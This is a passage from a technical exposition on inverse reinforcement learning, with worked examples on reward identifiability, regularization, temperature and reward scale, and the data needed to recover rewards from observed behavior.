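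The flat direction is (1, −0.5), or (1, −γ) in general. It gives the agent 1 for being in B and charges γ for choosing to go there, which is potential shaping with ψ(A) = 0 and ψ(B) = 1. The two features are linearly independent, since an agent can be in B without choosing to stay there. But apart from a start in B, every visit to B follows a choice to go there one step earlier, so under every policy

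visits to B = (probability of starting in B) + 0.5 × (choices to go to B).

The achievable feature expectations form a line segment in the plane, so a change in θ perpendicular to the segment adds the same amount to every policy's return.

A finite horizon removes the ambiguity. If the agent starts in A and makes only two choices, without discounting, the Hessian at θ = (1, 0) has diagonal entries 0.197 and 0.447 and off-diagonal entries 0.197. Its determinant is positive, so the weights are unique. Choosing to go to B at the last step no longer leads to a counted visit, which separates the features.

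Changing a feature can also make the weights unique. If the observer keeps the infinite horizon but replaces "goes to B" with "switches states", the only combination of "is in B" and "switches states" that is a shaping term is zero. The agent that loses 0.25 reward for each switch has weights (1, −0.25), and the observer can recover them exactly from its policy, although no state-only reward could explain its behavior.

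For finite discounted problems, the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives a condition that is easy to check. It uses one matrix whose columns are the features and another whose columns are a basis for the shaping terms. The policy determines the reward if and only if the rank of the two matrices side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks. In the two-state example, each matrix has rank 2. Side by side, they have rank 3 with "goes to B", so the condition fails, and rank 4 with "switches states", so it holds.

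The rank condition guarantees a unique reward, but the weights are unique only if the features are also linearly independent. If an observer includes the same feature twice, for instance, only the sum of its two weights affects the reward. A constant feature fails the rank condition because adding a constant to the reward is potential shaping. Indicators for every state fail too, since they add up to a constant. When the reward is a neural network instead, many parameter settings can produce the same reward function, so econirl doesn't treat the raw parameters as something to recover.

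### When no finite weights fit

Suppose the demonstrator always goes to B. Starting in A, its feature expectations are (1, 2), at the end of the segment, and the dual becomes

D(θ) = 2 log(1 + e^(−c)).

This is 0.627 at c = 1, 0.013 at c = 5 and 0.00009 at c = 10. It approaches zero, the entropy of a deterministic policy, but never reaches it, so gradient descent would increase the weights forever.

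The same thing happens whenever the demonstrated features lie on the boundary of the achievable set. If θ is finite, the soft-optimal policy's occupancy measure is in the interior of the set of occupancy measures, as we saw earlier, so its features are in the interior of the achievable set and can't match features on the boundary. (Where the achievable set is a segment, as here, its interior is the segment without its endpoints.)

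If there are finitely many states and actions and the demonstrator's feature totals lie in the interior of the achievable set, a finite solution always exists. For any direction in which the features can vary, some policy has a larger total than the demonstrator in that direction. Entropy is never negative, so D(θ) grows at least in proportion to the length of θ in that direction. Because D is convex and eventually rises in every direction except those where it is exactly flat, it has a minimum.

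But a deterministic demonstrator's feature expectations don't always lie on the boundary. An agent that starts in A and switches states at every step has feature expectations (0.667, 1.333), which lie inside the segment. The observer finds finite weights with c = log 2 = 0.693, and the fitted agent goes to B two thirds of the time from either state, because these features don't distinguish constant switching from random choice.

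Sampled features can also fall outside the achievable set. Suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability, but 60 of 100 recorded trajectories start in B. The recorded total for "is in B" is then 0.1 too high to be consistent with the recorded choices. Moving θ by t(1, −0.5) raises J* by 0.5t and θ·f_D by 0.6t, so the dual falls by 0.1t. It would be constant in this direction if the recorded starts matched the true probabilities, but here it decreases without bound as t grows. The observer can fix this by using the recorded starting states in J* as well.

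Random transitions cause the same difficulty, because an action's recorded outcomes rarely occur in exactly their true proportions. Ziebart and colleagues list two requirements for the dual to give the right solution. The features must be achievable, which they ensure by computing both sides of the constraint with the same transition probabilities, and the resulting policy must give every action positive probability. They note that allowing a small mismatch between the features relaxes both requirements.

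### What a norm penalty does

Penalizing large weights is a way of allowing such a mismatch. If the observer restricts θ to length at most B, then exchanging the minimum over weights with the maximum over policies turns the problem into maximizing

λH(π) − B‖f(π) − f_D‖.

The 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explains how the measure of mismatch depends on the limit placed on θ. Limiting the Euclidean length of θ penalizes the Euclidean distance between the feature vectors. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights penalizes only the largest mismatch in any one feature.

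A common alternative is to add (κ/2)‖θ‖² to the dual. This makes it strictly convex, and the penalty eventually outgrows any downward slope, so exactly one finite solution exists. It satisfies

f_D − f(π_θ) = κθ.

For the demonstrator that starts in A and always goes to B, the results are:

| κ | Weight on "is in B" | Weight on "goes to B" | Fitted probability of going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.908 |
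| 0.01 | 1.64 | 3.28 | 0.984 |
| 0.001 | 2.41 | 4.82 | 0.998 |

The behavior shows only that the agent prefers going to B. The size of the weights comes from κ.

Along a flat direction, the penalty determines which weights are selected, and the data can't support that selection. With the original demonstrator, who goes to B 62.2% of the time, a very small κ gives the shortest θ on the line of solutions, (0.2, 0.4), while the true weights are (1, 0). If the two actions swapped effects, the selected weights would predict that the agent chooses "go to A" with probability 0.426, but the true probability would be 0.622. Penalizing the sum of absolute weights gives (0, 0.5) instead.

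The selected reward also depends on the features' units. If "is in B" counted 10 for each visit instead of 1, the squared penalty would select a reward of 0.96 for being in B and 0.02 for going there, which is close to the truth only by luck. econirl makes a similar point about IQ-Learn, a method that learns soft action values and computes a reward from them. Its regularizer can pick one reward out of those that differ by shaping, but the choice reflects the form of the regularizer unless a further assumption identifies the reward.

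A weak penalty can also magnify sampling errors in a flat direction. In the example where 60 of 100 trajectories started in B, κ = 0.01 gives weights of about (8.2, −3.5) instead of (0.2, 0.4). Because ten more trajectories than expected started in B, an observer might conclude that the agent values B enormously and dislikes going there. To avoid this, the 2026 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggests removing the flat component of θ before computing the loss, so that all weights that produce the same behavior get the same loss.

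### Maximum likelihood and the dual

An observer could instead choose the weights that make the recorded actions most likely. Several accounts treat the two methods as the same. Ziebart and colleagues write that gradient methods applied to their dual converge to the maximum likelihood estimate, and econirl's term for the difference in features is "likelihood gradient". Whether the methods are the same depends on how the observer computes the demonstrated features and whether transitions are random.

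The comparison uses the decomposition of the return into skill and luck from our earlier discussion of random transitions. For any trajectory and any θ,

−λ log(probability of the actions) = J*(θ) − return + luck.

Here luck also includes how much better the starting state was than average. The dual D(θ) is J*(θ) minus the average return over the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call D the min-max objective because the observer chooses a reward to minimize the same quantity that the agent chooses a policy to maximize.

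With unlimited data, luck averages to zero whatever policy the demonstrator follows. The min-max objective is then λ times the average negative log-likelihood, so both methods select the same weights even if no reward in the class explains the demonstrator. On a finite sample, the two objectives agree if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, because luck is then zero on every trajectory. If only the starting state is random, they agree if the observer computes J* from the recorded starting states.

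They also agree on any sample if all the candidate rewards are myopic, because every soft value is then zero and chance cannot make one outcome better than another.

Otherwise the sample average of luck is generally not zero, and it depends on θ. This can make the likelihood non-convex, as the 2026 paper shows with a small example. An agent starts in state X with λ = 1. It chooses between a sure option, which moves it to Y, and a gamble, which leaves it in X or moves it to Y with equal probability. Neither option has a reward of its own. The agent finally chooses between "take", which gives a reward of θ_X in X or θ_Y in Y, and "leave", which gives zero reward. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent gambled, landed in Y and chose "take".

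| θ_X | θ_Y | Min-max objective | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher in the middle row than in the other two. The weights in the middle row are halfway between the others, so the negative log-likelihood isn't convex. Taking the payment in Y suggests that Y is valuable. Unless X is valuable too, that makes the gamble harder to explain, because it might have missed Y. The weights in the middle row make Y attractive and X unattractive, so they explain the gamble worst.

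The min-max objective avoids the problem by using less of the data. It depends on the trajectory only through its features, and no feature records the first choice, so the objective would be the same if the agent had taken the sure option and then the payment. The likelihood uses the gamble as evidence but is harder to optimize.

Ziebart and colleagues' statement is most reliable when the observer computes f_D from an estimated policy and the known transition probabilities. The dual then equals λ times the expected negative log-likelihood of data from that policy. If the observer instead uses raw feature counts from trajectories with random transitions, minimizing the dual generally doesn't maximize the likelihood of the recorded actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find the maximum likelihood weights in that case.

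## Temperature and the scale of the reward

The formulas that turn a policy into a reward all contain λ, and so far we have assumed that the observer knows it. An observer of people or animals rarely does. Not knowing λ adds another ambiguity, because scaling up the reward has the same effect on behavior as lowering the temperature.

Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies depend on the reward r and the temperature λ only through r/λ. If both are multiplied by the same positive number c, the return of every policy is multiplied by c, so the optimal policies stay the same and Q* becomes cQ*. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on Q*/λ, where c cancels. For an MCE agent, the whole objective E[Σ γ^t (r + λH)] is multiplied by c, so the same policy maximizes it.

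In the two-state example, the reward in B is 1 higher than in A, and with λ = 1 the agent goes to B with probability 0.622. If the reward in B is instead 10 higher and λ = 10, the soft values of A and B rise from 1.948 and 2.948 to 19.48 and 29.48. Going to B is now better than going to A by 5 instead of 0.5, but dividing by λ gives 0.5 again, so the probability is still 0.622.

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature λ̂ recovers the true reward multiplied by λ̂/λ, plus a shaping term. With λ unknown, the policy leaves three free numbers in the two-state example instead of two. (The exception is a policy that the zero reward also fits, because rescaling zero changes nothing.)

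### What survives a wrong temperature

A wrong λ changes the inferred reward only by positive scaling and shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that these are exactly the changes to r(s,a) that preserve the ranking of all policies by expected reward. They also prove that, for both the Boltzmann-rational and the MCE model, a wrong temperature is the only error in the behavior model that is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. The ranking is preserved even if the true temperature depends on the reward, as it would if the agent took more care when more was at stake, provided the temperature is the same in every state.

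A reward inferred with the wrong λ still predicts behavior in a new environment if the observer uses the same λ for the prediction and has resolved the shaping ambiguity by correctly assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

The ranking is enough for many purposes. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travelers prefer. Recommending a route requires knowing how travelers trade distance against traffic or hills. These trade-offs are ratios of reward weights, so λ cancels.

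An observer can't recover the size of the reward from behavior, or compare rewards between people. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a destination for a shared trip. From their past choices, an observer infers that Ann's r/λ is 1 higher for the beach and Ben's is 2 higher for the mountains. If both have λ = 1, the mountains give the higher total reward. If Ann's λ is 3 and Ben's is still 1, Ann's reward is 3 higher for the beach, so the beach gives the higher total. Each person's behavior is the same in both cases, so the observer can't tell which destination has the higher total reward.

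The same problem arises when a designer weighs an inferred reward against one measured separately. For example, a robot that could take a person to B at an energy penalty of 3 should do so if being there is worth 10 to the person, but not if it is worth 1.

### Rewards known in outside units

The observer can find λ if part of the reward is already known. Suppose a driver chooses between two toll lanes that lead to the same road, and one costs $1 more. The lanes have the same future value, so the log odds of taking the cheaper one are $1/λ. If she takes it 73.1% of the time, the log odds are 1 and λ is $1. The observer can then apply this λ to her other choices to express the rest of her reward in dollars.

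When two actions lead to different states, knowing the difference between their rewards may not be enough to determine λ, because shaping can also change that difference. For an MCE agent, the observer has |S| + 1 unknowns, λ and one soft value v(s) per state, but anchor actions with known rewards supply only |S| equations. In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that "go to A" gives 0 in A and 1 in B but assumes λ = 2 instead of 1. The anchor equations then give "go to B" rewards of 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, so going to B appears to earn 0.5 more than going to A in either state. For a general assumed value λ̂, this difference is 0.5(λ̂ − 1). An observer who also knows that the two actions are equally rewarding can conclude that λ is 1. At least one of the known rewards must be nonzero, since zero rewards are compatible with any scale.

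This is the most direct way to fix the scale, but it assumes that the driver is as noisy in her other decisions as she is at the toll booth. It also doesn't settle comparisons between people, because a dollar may matter more to one person than to another.

### A second kind of feedback

An observer might hope to find the scale by asking for another kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, consider demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and interventions in which a person stops a robot partway through its planned route. For comparisons, the probability of preferring trajectory 1 is

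exp(G₁/λ_c) / [exp(G₁/λ_c) + exp(G₂/λ_c)],

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and λ_c is the temperature for comparisons. Multiplying r, λ and λ_c by the same number leaves the probabilities of both demonstrations and comparisons unchanged. Together, the two kinds of data reveal the ratio λ/λ_c, which tells the observer how much noisier the person is when demonstrating, but not the size of either temperature. Assuming that the temperatures are equal doesn't help, because the common value is still unknown.

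Comparisons can fix the scale if one option has a known value, as when someone chooses between a trip to B and a $5 payment.

The formula Ghosal and colleagues print for demonstrations gives future entropy a weight of 1 at every temperature. Taken literally, this would let an observer learn the reward's scale from how much the agent values future randomness. The observer could do so only because the weight is fixed, and this information disappears when the weight is λ, as in the MCE model.

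### Choosing a scale by convention

Without outside information, the observer can set λ to 1 or require the reward vector to have length 1. Either convention is harmless for ranking policies, but neither adds information about the scale. Suppose Ann goes to B with probability 0.622 in the two-state example and Ben with probability 0.731, so their log odds are 0.5 and 1. Setting λ = 1 for both implies that Ben cares about B twice as much as Ann does, while giving their rewards the same size implies that Ann is twice as noisy. The length of a reward vector has no special meaning for behavior, because adding 1 to every reward changes the length but not the policy.

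Problems arise when the observer fixes both the temperature and the length of the weight vector. Suppose a person faces two separate choices, each between an option with one feature and an option worth nothing. The two features have weights 0.8 and 0.6, which form a vector of length 1, and the true λ is 1. The person chooses the option with the first feature 69.0% of the time and the option with the second 64.6% of the time. The table shows the weights, constrained to length 1, that best fit unlimited data from these choices.

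| Assumed λ | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 5.9 |

An observer who assumes λ = 0.2 expects a weight of 0.6 to produce the same choice 95% of the time. Fitting choices that are close to even shrinks one weight, but the other must then grow because the length is fixed. If the length were free, the observer would recover weights of 0.16 and 0.12, which have the correct ratio. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the theorem requires some candidate reward to fit the observed policy exactly under the wrong λ, and no vector of length 1 does.

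Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate the temperature and the reward together and treat a low temperature as expertise. They simulated operators steering a robot through maps with slow zones, busy areas and preferred roads. In 300 runs, each with up to 20 demonstrations, they compared joint estimation with an observer who assumed a temperature from the wrong expertise group. Regret was about 100 times larger with the wrong temperature.

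That number needs careful interpretation because the assumed temperature could be wrong by a factor of up to 1,000 (the temperatures ranged from 0.01 to 10), and the candidate rewards were too limited in size to compensate fully. In addition, the regret measure compares the soft values computed from the two rewards, so it would count a doubled reward as an error even though doubling doesn't change the ranking of policies.

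Joint estimation worked less well for the noisiest operators. After 20 demonstrations it could identify an operator as a novice but could not distinguish λ = 5 from λ = 10, and the estimates improved with 40. A second version of the method searched over continuous values, with limits on the weights and a normal prior on λ centered near 5. When the data determine only r/λ, the split into reward and temperature depends on such limits and priors.

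### Calibration with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues instead measure the temperature in a separate task. They tell a person which reward to pursue, record the choices, and pick the λ that makes those choices most likely. They then keep this λ fixed while inferring an unknown reward.

They first tested this on simulated people in a grid of 100 cells. Each cell had one of four colors, each color had a reward, and the vector of these four rewards had length 1. They calibrated using four known rewards, with five responses for each. The average error in 1/λ was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for interventions. They then inferred a new reward from five more responses and measured how much a policy optimized for the inferred reward lost under the true reward.

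When the simulated people were much noisier than the default λ = 1 implied, the calibrated temperature gave a much smaller loss than the default and about the same loss as the true temperature. When the people were less noisy than that, the default did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend assuming too much noise rather than too little, and the table above shows the same asymmetry.

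However, one of their arguments for this advice is wrong. They claim that if the person is optimal, the true reward maximizes the likelihood at any temperature the observer assumes. In the two-feature example, an optimal person would take both features every time, and the best-fitting reward of length 1 would be (0.71, 0.71) instead of the true reward, (0.8, 0.6).

They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, as the grid advanced six steps per second and the player kept sliding if no key was pressed. For each reward, Ghosal and colleagues estimated λ from the other four. The estimated λ did better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but the difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement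 was clearest when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), since λ also affects which question is most informative. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they aren't independent, and the p-values are probably too small if the test treated them as independent.

The study shows that a temperature estimated under one assigned reward can carry over to another, but not that it carries over to people's own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes a person can be made to adopt a given reward function. Suppose a person has λ = 1 in the calibration task but is more careful when pursuing their own goals, with λ = 0.5. Using the calibrated value will then make the inferred reward twice as large as it should be. Even if λ is the same in both tasks, the inferred reward is measured in the points used for calibration, so comparing two people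 this way assumes that a point is worth the same to both.

### Temperatures that differ between states

People may be more careful in some situations than in others, so λ may depend on the state. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, let

ℓ(s,a) = log [max π(b|s) / π(a|s)],

with the maximum over all actions b. At a known temperature, the loss from action a is λℓ(s,a). If each state has its own temperature, the loss becomes λ(s)ℓ(s,a). As we saw earlier, a shaping term and a set of losses can be combined freely, so the rewards that fit the policy are

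r(s,a) = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')|s,a] − λ(s)ℓ(s,a)

for any potential ψ and any positive λ(s). In a state where the agent chooses uniformly, ℓ is zero and λ(s) has no effect. Every other state adds one unknown. These unknowns don't overlap with shaping, because each reward has only one optimal value ψ and one set of losses.

If the temperature can differ between states in an unknown way, the two-state example has four free numbers, as many as the reward has entries. The probability of 0.622 in both states fits the original losses of 0.5 with λ = 1 everywhere, but it also fits losses of 0.1 in A and 1 in B with λ(A) = 0.2 and λ(B) = 2. As shown earlier, the second pair of losses reverses the ranking of always switching states and always staying. Behavior therefore doesn't determine this ranking, though it still determines the optimal policy, because the most probable action in each state is still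 the best one.

With two actions per state, an agent of this kind reveals no more than an optimal agent that takes every optimal action. With more actions, an observer can also compare mistakes within a state. If the log odds against one action relative to the best action are twice those against another, then the first action's value is twice as far below the best action's value, whatever λ(s) is. This gives |S|(|A| − 2) independent ratios of value gaps when no state has ties for the best action.

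For an MCE agent, λ(s) replaces λ in the reward formula:

r(s,a) = λ(s) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a].

Here the temperature can matter even where choices are uniform, because the agent values the entropy of those choices. In the two-door example, raising λ from 1 to 2 only in the room behind the right door increases that room's soft value from 1.693 to 2.386. The agent still splits its choices evenly in the room, but it chooses the right door more often.

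Letting the temperature vary between states also weakens the test for state-only rewards. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.25 for switching states, the log odds of going to B are 0.282 in A and 0.782 in B. No state-only reward explains both if the temperature is the same in both states. If the temperatures can differ, the observer can conclude that the agent is about 2.8 times as noisy in A as in B and that there is no penalty for switching.

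Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, models 1/λ(s) as a weighted sum of state features and points out that data from one person can't show which weights belong to the reward and which to the temperature. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a reward but differ in temperature, but this isn't enough without restrictions on the temperatures. If we multiply both everyone's λ(s) in a state and the losses there by the same number, nobody's choices change. We can therefore tell who is noisier in each state, but not whether everyone is noisier in one state than in another. Using only a few features for the reward and the temperature can rule out most of these changes, but separating the two then depends on having the right features. Lerner planned experiments with human data but didn't run them.

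### Temperatures that differ between people

Ignoring differences in temperature between people can distort the inferred reward even if they all share the same reward. Suppose two people with the same reward have temperatures of 1 and 10. In one choice the better option is worth 1 more, and in another it is worth 4 more. The person with temperature 1 takes the better option with probability 0.731 in the first choice and 0.982 in the second, while the person with temperature 10 does so with probability 0.525 and 0.599. If the observer pools their choices, the average probabilities are 0.628 and 0.790, with log odds of 0.52 and 1.33. The second difference in reward then looks 2.5 times as large as the first instead of 4 times. The observer would therefore prefer taking the worse option once in the second choice to taking it three times in the first, although this loses 4 units of reward instead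 of 3.

Keeping track of who made each choice solves this problem. The ratio is then 4 for each person, and the observer also learns that one temperature is ten times the other, though the overall scale remains unknown.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow people to differ in their rewards as well. Demonstrator i has temperature λ_i and acts on the weights θ + ε_i, where θ is the shared reward and ε_i is a personal bias. The behavior of demonstrator i depends only on

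u_i = (θ + ε_i)/λ_i.

For any θ and any temperatures, setting each person's bias to ε_i = λ_i u_i − θ fits the behavior perfectly. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true θ is not the only solution and that the method could set θ to zero and explain everyone's behavior by personal bias. They therefore penalize large biases, which amounts to assuming that people mostly want the same thing. The penalty doesn't determine the scale of the reward, because shrinking all rewards and temperatures by the same factor reduces the penalty without changing the fit.

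An experiment in a simulated grid world compared IRLEED with ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all demonstrations as coming from one agent. It tested 121 combinations of noise and bias, with five demonstrators each and 100 repetitions. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average. The gain was largest when the biases were large, especially if the demonstrators made few random errors, so much of it seems to come from modeling the biases rather than the temperatures.

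Their experiments on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, support the same conclusion. Each dataset combined demonstrations from three simulated demonstrators, and the methods learned from recorded data alone. Scores are relative to the best demonstrator, and the baseline is IQ-Learn, which this version of IRLEED builds on.

| Demonstrators | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, unbiased | 1.05 | 1.18 |
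| Not noisy, biased | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Noisy and biased | 0.81 | 1.34 |

These scores measure how well the learned policy performs, not whether the method found the right reward or temperatures. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in the grid world, where IRLEED removed a false preference for one corner that the ordinary method had learned from the demonstrators. They don't prove that IRLEED recovers a better reward in general.

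## Stability and the amount of data needed

The identification theorems assume that the observer knows the exact policy, but an observer has only a finite record of choices from which to estimate it. The amount of data needed to recover the reward depends on how errors in the estimated policy affect the reward estimate. The first step in the reward formulas, taking the logarithm of a probability, already magnifies some of these errors.

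Suppose an agent takes an action with probability 0.01 in some state, and the observer sees 1,000 choices there. The expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the estimated probability has a relative error of about 31%. A relative error in a probability causes an absolute error of roughly the same size in its logarithm, so the estimate of λ log π(a|s) is off by about 0.31λ. For an action with probability 0.5, the error after 1,000 choices is about 0.03λ. After n visits to a state, the standard error of log π(a|s) is about √((1 − π)/(nπ)), so the rare action needs about 99 times as many visits as the common one for the same precision.

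### How much noise is best

Take a single state with two actions, where the better one earns 1 more. The agent takes it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)), and an observer who knows λ estimates the reward gap as λ times the observed log odds. After n choices, the observed frequency has variance p(1 − p)/n. A small error ε in the frequency changes the log odds by ε/[p(1 − p)], so the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

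λ²/[n p(1 − p)].

| λ | p | Variance of the estimated gap | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Expected mistakes in that many choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 220/n | 22,000 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.924 | 2.3/n | 230 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1/n | 510 | 137 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 401/n | 40,000 | 19,000 |

Moderate noise is the most informative. A nearly optimal agent seldom makes the mistakes that reveal the size of the gap. A very noisy agent makes many, but its log odds are close to zero, and the observer has to multiply both them and their sampling error by a large λ. For a gap of 1, the variance is smallest at λ = 0.417, where it is 2.28/n and the agent takes the better action 92% of the time. In general, the best temperature is 0.417 times the gap.

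The first row understates the difficulty because the agent has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 22,000 choices, in which case the estimated gap is infinite. The variance formula is reliable only when the data contain many mistakes.

Also, no single temperature suits every decision. At λ = 0.417, the variance for a gap of 5 is about 28,000/n. An observer of such an agent can measure small reward differences accurately but may learn only a lower bound on large ones. This holds even if λ is unknown, because an observer who estimates the gap divided by λ has the same relative error.

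### Errors that spread between states

In an MDP, the reward formula also contains the soft values of other states, so an error in the estimated policy at one state can distort the inferred reward at another. How far the error spreads depends on the assumption the observer uses to determine those values.

Suppose the observer uses anchor actions, whose rewards are known. In the two-state example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the agent goes to B with probability 0.721 from either state. Let the observer overestimate the probability of "go to A" in state A as 0.308 instead of 0.279, which makes its logarithm 0.1 too high, and know everything else exactly. If "go to A" is the anchor in both states, the equation for v(A) is

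error in v(A) = −0.1 + 0.95 × error in v(A),

so v(A) is too low by 2. Since the anchor leads from B to A, v(B) is too low by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. These two errors nearly cancel in the reward formula. The reward for "go to B" comes out 0.24 too low in state A and 0.10 too low in state B.

Now suppose the anchor is staying in the current state. The error in v(A) is the same, but v(B) is exact because an agent that always stays in B never reaches A, so the error in v(A) no longer cancels. The reward for moving from A to B is 2.04 too low, and the reward for moving from B to A is 1.9 too high. Discounting can multiply errors by up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here, but an anchor that leads to the same state from everywhere, such as replacing a bus engine, prevents most of that growth in the reward.

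An observer who assumes a state-only reward doesn't need an anchor, but has to infer the values from how actions change the next state. If the actions change it very little, small errors in the log odds become large errors in the values. Suppose that λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and that in both states one action leads to B with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45. The equation for v is then

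log odds = 0.5 × 0.1 × [v(B) − v(A)].

An error of 0.05 in the log odds becomes an error of 1 in both the value difference and the inferred reward difference between B and A. If actions always succeeded, the error would be 0.1. If the true value difference is 1, the log odds are 0.05, so the agent takes the better action 51% of the time. The standard error of the log odds is 0.05 after 1,600 choices in one state. Reducing the error in the value difference to 0.1 would take 160,000 choices.

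For larger environments, the stability of recovery depends on the smallest singular value of the stacked transition differences from the kernel condition, excluding the zero that belongs to constant vectors. The error in v, apart from a constant, is at most λ times the error in the log odds, divided by γ and by this singular value. The singular value is 0.2 in the example and 2 when the actions always succeed. The kernel condition requires only that it be positive, so an environment can satisfy the condition and still require an unrealistic amount of data for recovery.

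The observer may also have to estimate the transition probabilities. After 1,000 trials of each action, the estimated shift of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.022, which adds an error of about 22% to the inferred value difference even if the observer knows the policy exactly.

### Choosing one reward as the target

To say that an estimate improves with more data, we need a single reward to compare it with. Unless an algorithm always targets the same member of the equivalence class, its estimates from different runs won't converge as the amount of data grows.

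*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* targets the least-squares reward. Among rewards that differ only by a shaping term, this is the one with the smallest average squared value, where each state-action pair is weighted by how often the agent visits it in the long run. Exactly one shaping term achieves this minimum.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses its generalization of the anchor method, which sets the average reward in each state under a reference policy μ to a known function g(s), such as zero. With λ = 1, the observer can compute the target in two steps:

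1. Estimate log π(a|s), which is an ordinary classification problem with the state as input and the action as label.
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and estimate the action values Q of the policy μ under it, by repeated regression on the observed transitions. The target is Q(s,a), minus its average under μ in that state, plus g(s).

The paper calls the method GenPQR, for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. In the two-state example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, we get the following targets if μ chooses both actions equally often and g is zero:

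| State | Action | Original reward | Least-squares reward | Zero-mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to A | 0 | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| A | go to B | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| B | go to A | 1 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| B | go to B | 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

All three rewards lead the agent to B 62.2% of the time. But the least-squares reward for being in B is only 0.2 higher than for being in A, and the zero-mean reward is the same for both. An estimator can therefore converge to its target without getting any closer to the agent's actual reward. The zero-mean target equals the agent's reward only if the agent's rewards average to zero under μ. The least-squares target depends on the agent's visits, so two agents with the same reward can have different targets.

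This doesn't matter for comparing policies in the original environment. For predictions about a changed environment, an error bound covers only the distance from the estimate to the target, so we still have to add the distance from the target to the truth.

### How fast the error falls

The least-squares target is unusually stable. The observer takes the logarithm of the estimated policy, multiplies it by λ, and subtracts the part that shaping can explain. Geometrically, this is a perpendicular projection, which never moves two points further apart. The error in the reward is therefore no larger than the error in λ log π, with no factor of 1/(1 − γ). *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* combines this with a bound for maximum likelihood. If a class of policies with about D parameters contains the true one, the average squared error after N consecutive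 steps is at most of order

λ² D τ/N,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. The theorem requires finitely many actions, a smallest probability that every policy in the class gives to every action, and an observer who can carry out the projection exactly.

An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't carry it out exactly. The paper approximates them with a limited set of basis functions, and the approximation error is multiplied in the reward by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 38 when γ = 0.95. So the discount factor matters again when the dynamics are uncertain.

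The 1/N rate also requires a policy class with a fixed number of parameters. If the observer assumes only that the soft action values are functions of k state coordinates with smoothness b, the squared error falls as N to the power −2b/(k + 2b). For b = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.4 times as much data with one coordinate and 32 times as much with sixteen. The paper proves a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can achieve a faster rate across all such problems. The two bounds concern slightly different targets, because the lower bound is for rewards with a fixed shaping term, while the shaping term of the least-squares reward changes with the policy.

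For GenPQR, the difficulty depends on the reference policy μ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves an error bound that contains the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), where π is the agent's policy. If μ always picks an anchor action that the agent takes 1% of the time, this factor is 10. If μ is uniform over five actions and the agent takes the rarest 1% of the time, it is 4.5. If μ = π, it is 1, but the observer then needs to know the agent's average reward in each state to recover the true reward. The bound also has terms for regression errors and for how well the data cover the states that μ would visit. With function classes of fixed complexity, and ignoring error from regressions that can't represent the action values, the squared error again falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

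The bound also contains an unnecessarily large factor for rare actions. The proof multiplies by 2/p, where p is the smallest action probability, to convert a guarantee about the fitted policy's likelihood into one about the squared error of log π. The corresponding step in the least-squares analysis needs a factor of only log(1/p) + 2. For p = 0.01, these factors are 200 and 6.6.

The factor of 6.6 is compatible with the 31% error with which we started because both papers average the squared error over the agent's own choices. An action with probability π has a squared error of λ²(1 − π)/(nπ) after n visits to its state, but it enters the average with weight π, so it contributes only λ²(1 − π)/n. These contributions sum to λ²(|A| − 1)/n over all actions, however rare some of them are. The average can therefore be small while the rewards of rare actions remain very uncertain.

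### Linear rewards and the Hessian norm

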